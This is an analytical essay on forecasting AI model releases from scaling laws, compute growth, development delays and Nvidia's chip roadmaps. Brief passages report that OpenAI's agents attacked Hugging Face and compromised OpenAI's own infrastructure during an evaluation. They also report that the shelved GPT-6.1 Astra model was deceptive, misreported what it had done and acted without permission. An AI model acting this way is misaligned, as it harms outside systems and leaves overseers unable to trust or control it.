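Developers measure how well pre-training has worked by the model's loss on text it was not trained on. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it a probability of one has a loss of zero.

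*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., OpenAI, 2020) found that loss falls roughly in proportion to compute to the power of −0.05. Multiplying compute by 100 therefore cuts loss by about a fifth (100^−0.05 ≈ 0.79). A model with a loss of 2.0 would improve to about 1.6, and the typical probability it gives the right token would rise from about 14 percent to 20 percent. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute.

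DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2022) corrected the advice from Kaplan's team to use most of any extra compute for a larger model. Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models and found that the number of parameters and the amount of text should grow equally fast, so 100 times the compute should be used to train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and used the same compute, because it was trained on more than four times as much text. A developer who divides a hundredfold increase in compute badly between model size and text therefore gets less from it.

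The formula also includes a minimum loss, or floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly. On DeepMind's test text the floor was about 1.69. For a run with GPT-3's compute, split in the recommended way, the formula gives a loss of about 1.96, and for a run 100 times larger, about 1.83. Total loss falls by 7 percent, while the part above the floor roughly halves. Both figures describe the same improvement, which is far smaller than the 100-fold increase in compute.

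Nobody has a formula for converting a model's loss into its abilities. In OpenAI's April 2025 discussion, staff described loss as predictable but called the way lower loss turns into greater intelligence "mysterious".

OpenAI's own figures show how much a small change in loss can matter. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the company's internal measurements of log-perplexity, another name for this loss. On code from OpenAI's internal codebase, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open mathematical problems that the company had been posing to its models for more than a year. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 is about a sixth, and it means the typical probability the model assigned to the right token rose from 40 percent to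 47 percent.

Part of that change in ability probably came from elsewhere. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that everything about the models was improving at the same time, so a correlation between loss and mathematical results does not show that one caused the other. On the same chart, GPT-5.2, from late 2025, has nearly the same loss as GPT-4, from early 2023, although users saw large improvements in between. Mowshowitz concluded that almost all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training and reasoning. OpenAI also acknowledges that loss does not capture every gain in ability, since step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its log-perplexity.

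The chart doesn't show how loss responds to compute, because it plots loss against dates. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the data but wished for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. The loss figures are also in doubt. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which alters the scores, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape was partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. This explanation combines the two factors in the effective-compute formula.

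Pachocki wrote that it was not obvious in advance which new abilities would appear at which level of loss. He expects more "transformative" ones at losses between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. A company could therefore correctly forecast its compute, and even its loss, and still be unable to tell customers what the product will do.

### How benchmark scores have responded

The effect of compute is easier to isolate by comparing models that differ in little else. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Since algorithms can't have changed much in that time, tmychow used these models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute, then extended the trend line to GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the line. This is decent evidence that extra compute still raised scores roughly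 as much as it had before. It isn't conclusive, because the line comes from another company's models and OpenAI had also improved its post-training since GPT-4.

GPT-4.5 disappointed people even though its performance was on trend, because customers compared it with the many models better than GPT-4 that OpenAI had released in the two years since GPT-4. According to Fortune (2025), GPT-4.5 cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o. It also did worse on the benchmarks shown at its launch than o3-mini, a small reasoning model about 50 times cheaper.

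The mismatch between benchmark scores and training compute was even clearer across the industry. Epoch AI found that most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Meanwhile, the best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. This acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Anyone projecting ability from the growth of training compute would have expected progress to slow.

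Lists of large models can miss the opposite case, in which a developer uses a lot of compute and gets a weak model. Epoch AI looked for models that might have used more than 10^25 FLOP partly by checking which ones had benchmark scores matching those of models known to have used that much. This method could miss a weak model with a very large but undisclosed training run. Epoch AI does know of some large models that disappointed, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating competitors' best models.

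### Why GPT-5 broke the pattern

In its explanation of GPT-5, Epoch AI says that until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Researchers then found ways to use far more reinforcement learning to teach models to reason step by step. Using these methods, a developer could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute.

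In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, GPT-4.5 costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could match its performance after $20 million of pre-training, so the final run would cost $22 million instead of $202 million. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving on pre-training a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark. The estimate also covers only the final run. OpenAI's total spending on research computing was rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, because finding such methods takes many experiments.

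The new methods let OpenAI beat GPT-4.5 with less compute. OpenAI could also have applied them to GPT-4.5 itself, but according to Epoch AI, post-training a model that large would have needed more time, experiments and specially made training data than OpenAI had. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors, including Anthropic, whose models had been better at programming. Some people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

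A shortage of chips pointed the same way. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, while a run of 100 times GPT-4's compute would have occupied about 800,000 H100s for months, as Transformer reported. Transformer relied heavily on Epoch AI, so its article does not independently confirm the account. The Information reported a less flattering reason, that OpenAI had recently struggled with pre-training. On the log-perplexity chart, OpenAI's base models barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the expensive GPT-4.5. That is consistent with either explanation, and both may well be true.

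By the time OpenAI staff described the hundredfold convention in April 2025, a bar labelled with a future GPT number also no longer represented a fixed amount of compute. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5, in which case OpenAI settled the number only after seeing the result. In February 2025, OpenAI had defined GPT-5 by what the product would include, describing it as a unified system that would incorporate its o3 reasoning model and be able to use all its tools.

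Epoch AI expected the saving in compute to be temporary. By one estimate it cites, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started with a hundredth of the compute used for pre-training would match it in eight months. After that, each further increase would take as much compute as a larger pre-training run.

### The multiplier as a statement about inputs

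A reasonable defence of figures like Nagasaki's is that "100 times" always referred to the resources that go into a model, and was accurate in that sense. GPT-3 and GPT-4 fit it within a factor of about three, and the Llama comparison suggests that GPT-4.5 performed about as well as its compute predicted. On this view, the public was mistaken to read a statement about inputs as a promise about results.

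The defence works for the convention as OpenAI's staff described it in 2025, but less well for the slide, whose bars showed relative performance rather than compute. It also fails for GPT-5, even by its own standard, because the input fell.

The figure might be justified if it refers to effective compute, because a tenfold saving from reasoning methods could count as a gain in algorithmic efficiency. But researchers estimate efficiency by checking how much compute a model needs to reach a given score. A multiplier that includes efficiency therefore depends on how well models perform, and no one can calculate it for a future model by counting chips. A company can plan its purchases of computing power several years ahead with some confidence, but it can only guess from past rates how efficient methods that its researchers have not yet invented will be.

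## From a trend line to a release date

One line of algebra turns a steady growth rate into a date. If a quantity multiplies by g every year, it has multiplied by g^T after T years. Setting g^T equal to the multiplier M and taking natural logarithms of both sides gives the number of years the gain needs:

T = ln(M) / ln(g)

A hundredfold gain (M = 100) takes 2.0 years at a growth rate of 10 times a year, 2.9 years at 5 times and 4.2 years at 3 times. The estimate varies by more than two years depending on the growth rate, which companies seldom print on their charts.

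### The date on the 2024 slide

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and the "GPT Next" slide put the next model in 2024. Even a model released in December 2024 would have had only 21 months, or 1.75 years, to gain a factor of 100, which requires growth of 100^(1/1.75), or about 14 times a year.

Raw training compute has grown much more slowly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) reports that compute for leading language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, and Epoch AI elsewhere gives a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6 times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also uses about 5. At that rate, a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute was due in January 2026. The interval gives dates from October 2025 to July 2026, so even the fastest rate in it would not have produced such a model in 2024. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a model 100 times larger every two years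 would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he considered unrealistic, but he thought one every three years might be feasible.

Effective compute, which also counts better algorithms, grows faster. Epoch AI has used a central estimate of 3 times a year for algorithmic progress, with a range of 2 to 6. Multiplying 5 by 3 gives 15 times a year, just above the 14 that the slide's projection required.

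| Assumed growth per year | Years to 100 times | Date, counting from GPT-4's release |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times (algorithms alone) | 4.2 | May 2027 |
| 5 times (raw compute alone) | 2.9 | January 2026 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | March 2025 |
| 15 times (raw compute and algorithms) | 1.7 | November 2024 |

The slide's date thus fits the growth of effective compute, but its multiplier better fits the past growth of raw compute. Whoever made the slide may have combined a hundredfold step, which took nearly three years between GPT-3 and GPT-4, with a date less than two years away. Or the year may have come from a product plan rather than a growth rate.

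The agreement with 15 times a year is also weaker than it looks, because the 3 times a year from better algorithms is much less certain than the 5 times from raw compute. The 3 matches the finding that the compute needed for a given result halves every 8 months, which is a gain of 2.8 times a year. But the conference version of Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months for that halving time, which means a gain of anywhere from 64 times a year down to 1.5. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose writer worked on some of these estimates, lists published figures and error bars running from 1.1 to 300 times a year. The writer's best guess, including post-training, is 10 times, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. Combined with 5 times a year for raw compute, that interval puts the hundredfold gain between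 January 2024 and March 2025. The slide's year is inside that range, but the range is too wide for the match to be strong support.

Multiplying the two rates also assumes that they are independent, and they may not be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some innovations save more compute the larger the training run. In its experiments, as Epoch AI describes them, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Two changes that depend on scale account for most of the gain it measured. If that holds for large models, part of the "algorithmic" gain appears only because developers keep adding compute, and a developer whose compute stops growing will not get the full 3-times-a-year gain. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the study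 extrapolated to 10^23. Dependence on scale also doesn't explain why models kept improving in a period when training compute hardly grew. Epoch AI thinks the explanation is probably better data.

### Where the trend stops being a guide

Even a well-measured industry trend may not hold for a particular company. OpenAI aimed for a tenfold increase in raw compute from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and the two releases were 23 months apart, so its compute grew about 3.2 times a year. At that pace, OpenAI would reach 100 times GPT-4's compute in early 2027. Based on the supply of chips, You independently guessed that nobody would do a new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP, which is only about 50 times GPT-4's compute, before 2027.

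GPT-4.5 had roughly 80 times GPT-4's effective compute on the central estimate, and it came out two months after the end of 2024. The slide was therefore fairly accurate about effective compute, but it was a poor product forecast. Customers found GPT-4.5 disappointing, and the reasoning model that impressed them in 2024 got its gains from a new kind of post-training.

Growth rates also change. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared and Nagasaki showed his slide, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. A gain of 28 points takes 2 years at the faster rate and 4.7 years at the slower one.

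Growth in raw training compute could slow because part of it has come from longer training runs, whose length has grown about 1.4 times a year. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer who waited would have better chips and algorithms. It expects the leading developers to reach that limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Compute would then grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5, and a hundredfold gain would take 3.6 years instead of 2.9. Chip supply is a tighter limit, since the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5 times a year since 2024. Training runs can't outgrow that supply indefinitely without taking chips from other uses.

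Progress may also speed up. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If the pace doubles, a gain that used to take two years takes one, so a company's chart made before the change would have projected release dates that were too late.

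### From chips to a product

A trend line fitted to past releases already includes the usual interval between buying chips and shipping a model. A particular release departs from the line when a stage in that interval takes more or less time than usual, and each stage has its own causes of delay.

Training a new model requires chips and a data centre to house them. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, so the sites that will be ready in 2028 are mostly under construction or on order in 2026. New types of chip add a further delay before anyone finishes training a model on them. In an April 2025 discussion quoted in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, an OpenAI staff member said that the GPT-4.5 project had begun "basically two years ago or so", when the team knew a big new cluster was coming. Preparation took about a year before training started.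 This timing fits OpenAI's statement in May 2024 that it had "recently begun" to train its next frontier model, which was therefore probably GPT-4.5.

Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that even with the new cluster, the company did not have enough compute in one place for another tenfold jump and had to train across several clusters, according to notes on the discussion by Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing. That required a different way of keeping track of the model's state during training, and several teams had to finish their parts at about the same time.

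Once training began, nobody knew when it would finish. The estimated completion date on the team's status tracker "constantly shifted", from about two years away to something tangible. This seems to have been mainly because the run started far below its expected speed and the engineers repaired it as it went. New hardware fails often at first, and the team launched with known problems because fixing them all beforehand would have delayed the run unreasonably. One bug, in rarely used code for adding up numbers, caused several failures that had looked unrelated. Performance rose sharply once the engineers had fixed a few such problems. In this case the date moved earlier, so a forecast based on the first weeks would have been much too pessimistic.

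Epoch AI estimated that the GPT-4.5 training run lasted 90 to 165 days. If OpenAI started it in May 2024, the run ended between late August and mid-November, leaving three and a half to six months for the remaining work before the release in February 2025. When Nagasaki showed 2024 on his slide in early September, OpenAI may still have been training the model that most resembled the next bar.

A company can also delay the start of training. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend). He said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei considered six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely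 more than a few months apart. Pre-training comes early in development, so outsiders will not see the effect on a release for months, and Anthropic could still recover some of the time in later stages.

### Post-training and safety testing

Post-training, once a small part of model development, now often involves letting a model run code and use tools, so a security problem can stop post-training.

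That happened in the summer of 2026. During an evaluation, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran code for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was part of this response. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, with no start date given. The new monitoring also continues to use compute, equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute it monitors (inference means running a model rather than training it). A fixed pool of chips therefore does about a sixth less of its original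 work.

The delay did not affect all of OpenAI's work equally. On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it restricted work on Astra to more secure systems. In the following week, the share of chips going to Astra-class models in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by 59 percent. Researchers shifted capacity to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. A pause on one model can thus bring another forward. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reported for the Chinese business news site Yicai that Altman said OpenAI still expected to launch new models soon but that the pause would affect releases further out. If the next launch arrived on time, a reader could wrongly conclude that the pause had delayed nothing.

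Safety testing comes late, when a company may already have a launch date in mind. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not, because the model had failed its alignment tests. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points, as quoted by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

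News outlets described the decision differently. CNA wrote that OpenAI was "scrapping" the release, while CBS News' headline, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, suggested a postponement. A cancellation and a postponement are very different outcomes for a forecaster, but both show how little a growth trend helps this close to launch. OpenAI had finished training the model and was days or weeks from launch, but still did not release it on the planned date.

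### Serving users, naming the model and deciding to ship

A company needs chips to run a finished model, but its existing customers are already using many of them. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5, Altman said it was "out of GPUs", the processors that run the models, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The model was so expensive to run that OpenAI had not decided whether to keep offering it to developers long term, Fortune reported. Serving users also slows work on the next model. According to You's estimate, a run of 10^27 FLOP in 2025 would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. He called that "pretty irresponsible" for a company that also had to serve customers and run experiments.

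The choice of name can move a forecast date by months without changing any model. On the day GPT-4.5 came out, Alex Kantrowitz of the newsletter Big Technology asked Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, why it was not GPT-5. Chen placed the model at the "next order of magnitude", in line with OpenAI's numbering convention. If OpenAI had called it GPT-5, as it may once have intended, forecasts of GPT-5's release would have been judged against February 2025 instead of August, a difference of more than five months.

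The last step is the decision to release, which competition can bring forward. According to Transformer, OpenAI could have waited another year in the hope of training a much larger model for GPT-5. Under pressure from rivals, it changed what GPT-5 was and released it earlier. On a chart with a bar for "GPT-5", the date would have looked right, but the bar's height would have been wrong.

Outsiders have trouble telling why a company delays a release. Some Chinese commenters whom Liu quoted suspected that a company might use a safety pause to explain away a disappointing training run. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes made near-term sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes did not. The reason for a delay matters for the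 next forecast because a developer that delayed for safety may be ready to ship once it has better safeguards, while one with a poor model may have to train it again.

### How small delays add up

A project can be very likely to finish late even if each of its stages will probably finish on time. Suppose a company plans a model in five consecutive stages: preparing the cluster, pre-training, post-training, safety testing and launch. Each stage has a 70 percent chance of finishing on schedule, a 20 percent chance of running two months late and a 10 percent chance of running six months late. No stage finishes early, and a delay in one does not affect the chance of a delay in another.

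Suppose a project has five stages, done one after another. Each stage independently has a 70 percent chance of finishing on time, a 20 percent chance of finishing two months late, and a 10 percent chance of finishing six months late. The chance that all five finish on time is 0.7^5, or 17 percent. The average delay per stage is 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 1 month, so the average delay for the project is five months.

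| Delay to the finished product | Chance of a delay this long or shorter |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| 2 months | 41% |
| 4 months | 55% |
| 6 months | 70% |
| 8 months | 85% |
| 12 months | 95% |

The median delay is four months, but a few very late outcomes raise the average to five. In this example, no stage can finish early, but a bad one can add half a year. The probabilities are invented, but the lopsided distribution is realistic wherever a stage has more ways to go wrong than to go unexpectedly well.

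The chance that a yearly chart is correct depends on the planned launch date within the year, which the chart doesn't show. If the company plans to launch on 1 April, the product can be eight months late and still come out in the right year, so the chart has an 85 percent chance of being correct. If the company plans to launch on 1 October, the product can be no more than two months late, and the chance falls to 41 percent.

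Real delays are correlated, since one chip shortage can slow pre-training, post-training and the launch together. In the extreme case, where all five stages are either on time or equally late, the project has a 70 percent chance of finishing on time, a 20 percent chance of being ten months late and a 10 percent chance of being two and a half years late. The average delay is still five months, but the project finishes on time far more often than if the delays were independent, and its worst delays are much longer.

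Managers can make up for some delays by running stages side by side, cutting a test short or, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, shipping a smaller model than the trend implied. But overlapping stages can also cause delays, because work that depends on two things has to wait for the slower one. If the cluster and the training code each have an independent 70 percent chance of being ready on the planned day, pre-training has only a 49 percent chance of starting then.

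Some products never ship, which leaves the average delay undefined because a cancelled model has no finish date, but the median can still be calculated. If the company in the example cancels one project in twenty, about 52 percent of all its projects still finish within four months of the plan, so the median delay remains four months.

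## Chip makers' roadmaps

Nvidia's roadmaps are easier to check than OpenAI's slide because they give each product a name, a launch period and a speed in operations per second. Nvidia also updates the roadmap every year, so readers can see what has changed. It published roadmaps regularly between 2012 and 2017, then kept them private for a few years, according to The Next Platform. The current series began in October 2023 with a slide in a financial presentation. By June 2024 the roadmap reached 2027, and in March 2025 Nvidia extended it to 2028.

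### Nvidia's counting rules

The speeds on the roadmap depend on how Nvidia counts. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, calls Nvidia's counting rules "Jensen math", after Jensen Huang, the co-founder who ran Nvidia until November 2026. *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, which Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote for the firm, describes three of these rules.

Nvidia's headline speeds assume a kind of sparsity in which two of every four numbers in a model are zero and the chip can skip them. This halves the work and doubles the quoted speed. Nvidia quotes the H100 at 1,979 teraflops (a teraflop is 10^12 operations a second) in a 16-bit format, but its speed on ordinary, or dense, numbers is 989. According to Patel and colleagues, no one uses this kind of sparsity. Using the headline figure doubles an estimate of training compute. At full speed for a hundred days, 10,000 H100s would perform 8.5 × 10^25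 operations by the dense figure and 1.7 × 10^26 by the headline one.

Nvidia also adds together the traffic in both directions when it quotes the speed of its connections. The NVLink version that joins Blackwell GPUs can send 900 gigabytes a second and receive 900, which Nvidia quotes as 1.8 terabytes a second. Networking companies normally quote one direction.

In March 2025 Nvidia began counting each die, a single piece of silicon, as a GPU. It had previously counted packages, which hold one or more dies together with their memory. Blackwell and Rubin packages both contain two dies, and a standard rack of either contains 72 packages. Nvidia named the Blackwell rack NVL72 but the Rubin rack NVL144, after its 144 dies. Huang apologised on stage for the change, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU*.

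A year later Nvidia went back to NVL72 for the Rubin rack without comment, as Lockwood (2026) noticed in *GTC 2026 recap*. As a result, two labels changed meaning between one roadmap and the next.

| Label | Meaning in March 2025 | Meaning in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NVL144 | Rubin rack with 72 packages | Kyber rack with 144 packages |
| NVL576 | Kyber rack with 144 packages | Eight linked racks with 576 packages in all |

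Kyber is Nvidia's code name for a new rack that is denser than its present one, Oberon. Lockwood, a specialist who was at the 2026 conference, thought Kyber looked half as dense as it had a year earlier, but found the size of the change hard to work out because of the new names. By The Next Platform's figures, Kyber had 144 packages in both years.

A counting rule that applies to every product doesn't affect the multiplier between two chips, since doubling both quoted speeds leaves their ratio unchanged. The rules mislead people when Nvidia changes one between two products, as it did with the rack names, or when a buyer compares an Nvidia chip with a rival chip whose maker counts more strictly.

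### Taking apart "14 times"

In March 2025 Nvidia said that a Rubin Ultra rack, due in the second half of 2027, would have 14 times the performance of a Blackwell Ultra rack, due in the second half of 2025. Nvidia's other figures are enough to reconstruct that ratio. The speeds below are for dense 4-bit calculations, and a petaflop is 10^15 operations a second.

| | Blackwell Ultra rack | Rubin rack | Rubin Ultra rack |
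|---|---|---|---|
| Packages per rack | 72 | 72 | 144 |
| Dies per package | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Petaflops per package | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Petaflops per die | 7.5 | 25 | 25 |
| Petaflops per rack | 1,080 | 3,600 | 14,400 |
| Multiple of Blackwell Ultra | 1 | 3.3 | 13.3 |

The Rubin Ultra rack has twice as many packages, and each performs 6.7 times as many operations, so the rack performs 13.3 times as many. Nvidia rounded the two totals to 15 and 1.1 exaflops (thousands of petaflops), a ratio of 13.6. Its figures for training in the 8-bit format, 5 and 0.36 exaflops, give a ratio of 13.9. The figure of 14 is a fair summary of these ratios.

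But much of the gain comes from using more silicon. The factor of 6.7 is the product of twice as many dies in each package and 3.3 times as many operations per die. The rack therefore has four times as many dies. All of the improvement in the dies was due to arrive with the ordinary Rubin rack in 2026. Patel and colleagues expected it to come from a newer manufacturing process, more space on each die for arithmetic units, larger units and more power.

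Customers have to pay for the extra silicon and supply it with electricity. Huang said the Rubin Ultra rack would draw 600 kilowatts, so the gain for a data centre with a fixed power supply depends on speed per kilowatt, which the 14-fold figure does not measure. The figure also covers only arithmetic speed. The rack's memory would be about 7 times as large as the Blackwell Ultra rack's and about 8 times as fast, so a task that mostly waits for data from memory would run about 8 times as fast.

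Nvidia also advertises gains in throughput, the number of tokens a machine can produce for users, and those figures vary even more. In its March 2026 keynote, Huang claimed that Rubin has ten times Blackwell's throughput on the most valuable services, which need fast answers (Nvidia, *Transcript*, 2026). He raised this to 35 times if the customer adds chips based on technology Nvidia licensed from Groq, a specialist in fast inference. A headline about the same product could use either figure, or the 3.3 or 5 times that come from arithmetic alone.

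The larger claims are not necessarily exaggerated. In the keynote, Huang said he had claimed that Blackwell would do 35 times as much work per watt as its predecessor, Hopper, and that SemiAnalysis had then measured 50 times. But in 2024 he had joked that one of his figures was "CEO math, which is not accurate, but it is correct" (King and Savov, 2024, *Nvidia says next-gen AI platform Rubin to come in 2026*).

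### Blackwell and Rubin

The roadmap does not make clear whether its dates refer to announcement or shipment, as The Next Platform complained, and the gap can be long. Nvidia announced its Grace processor in May 2022 and began shipping it in early 2023, so the roadmap could have listed it under either year.

Nvidia announced its Blackwell chips in 2024. In August, Wong (2024), in *Nvidia’s upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more*, relayed a report from The Information that a design flaw had delayed them. According to the report, Nvidia had told Microsoft about the problem, and large shipments were not expected before the first quarter of 2025. Nvidia replied that production was "on track to ramp" later in 2024.

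Both accounts fit what followed. Microsoft had its first GB200 NVL72 rack, the original Blackwell system, running in October 2024, according to Lockwood. In March 2025, The Next Platform described the same machines as shipping but still ramping up. Whether Blackwell was late also depends on which roadmap is used. Nvidia's October 2023 roadmap listed its next generation, which became Blackwell, under 2025 with placeholder names such as X100. Volume shipments in early 2025 were on time by that roadmap but late by the company's 2024 plans.

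Nvidia's roadmap was most accurate for Rubin. Nvidia first gave its date as 2026 in June 2024, more than two years ahead, and in March 2025 narrowed that to the second half of the year. In July 2026, Huang told reporters that reports of a delay were "not true" and that the system was already in production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*. Rubin shipped on schedule and brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, which ended on 25 October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). By November, Google, Microsoft and Oracle had Rubin racks running in their clouds, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).

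The speed held up as well as the date, as Nvidia gave 3.6 exaflops for the rack in March 2025 and repeated the figure a year later. But whether the date was accurate can depend on which event is counted. Nvidia confirmed production in January 2026 and sent out samples in February, and Microsoft had a first rack running by 16 March. Counting the first working rack at a customer's site would put Rubin in the first half of 2026, before the period on the roadmap. Production shipments, which are closer to a release, began in the second half.

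### Rubin CPX and Kyber

Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a chip for running models on very long inputs, on 9 September 2025 and said it would ship at the end of 2026. On 24 December, Groq announced that it had licensed its technology to Nvidia. On 16 March 2026, Nvidia presented a rack of Groq chips and left Rubin CPX off the roadmap. Lockwood concluded that Nvidia had dropped the chip within about three months of announcing it, while The Next Platform thought it might be too early to write it off.

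Hardwareluxx's *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* (2026) reports that Nvidia later said it had not cancelled the chip. It also reports a forecast by Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who follows Asian suppliers, that a redesigned Rubin CPX would arrive in the first quarter of 2027. 李's Chinese-language report, *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目*, gives the same quarter for the start of production, which comes before a product goes on sale. Hardwareluxx gives the new memory as 288 gigabytes, while 李 gives 168, which matches 李's total of about 1.34 terabytes for a tray of eight chips. If the redesigned chip ships, Nvidia will have delivered a product called Rubin CPX, but late and with a different kind of memory.

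The Kyber rack is harder to judge because its scheduled date has not arrived. In March 2025 Nvidia scheduled it for the second half of 2027, to house Rubin Ultra. According to Patel and colleagues, the rack on show then was a test version built around Blackwell, and Nvidia had not settled the design. In March 2026 Huang showed the midplane, a circuit board that replaces thousands of cables between the GPUs and their switches.

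On 5 July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had slipped by more than a year, to 2028, because the midplane was hard to manufacture. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) described a board of 78 layers, nearly a square metre in area, with wires no more than 25 micrometres apart. SemiAnalysis also said that Nvidia had dropped a stopgap of two ordinary racks placed back to back, after its largest customers objected.

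Nvidia told Tom's Hardware, "Our roadmap is intact," but gave no details when asked follow-up questions, so the site could not tell whether Nvidia meant the original roadmap or a revised one. Tu (2026), in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*, reported that Nvidia denied the rumour, but its statement to Tom's Hardware falls short of a denial, because a roadmap that still lists Kyber with the date changed to 2028 could also be called intact. Tu's sources among Taiwanese suppliers thought the problem was unlikely to alter Nvidia's chip roadmap, which suggests that a rack can be delayed without delaying the chips.

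The chip itself has also changed, according to several reports. In August, the column *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra開発中止の真相* (大原, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said that two successive prototypes of the four-die package had failed when the layer that wires the dies together warped and connections came loose. Nvidia is now reportedly planning a two-die version. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*, it has also tested versions with 192 or 256 gigabytes of memory, instead of the announced terabyte, because memory is scarce.

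If these reports are right, Nvidia could sell a product named Rubin Ultra in 2027, as promised, with less than a quarter of the promised "14 times" gain. A two-die package at Rubin's speed performs 50 petaflops, and an Oberon rack holds 72 packages, so the 2027 machine would reach 3,600 petaflops. That is 3.3 times the Blackwell Ultra rack and matches the Rubin rack already on sale. Moving the two-die chip to Kyber in 2028 would double this to 6.7 times.

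The evidence for a delay is substantial but not conclusive. Most coverage of Kyber traces back to SemiAnalysis, so repetition in the press adds little. Nvidia's omission of Rubin Ultra from a slide at the Computex trade show in June 2026 is stronger evidence, although the slide also omitted the Groq chips and so may have been a partial list. On 17 November Nvidia again said that its roadmap was "on track", in a statement by its interim chief executive, Colette Kress. Nobody will know whether the 2027 date was right until the end of that year.

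### The record so far

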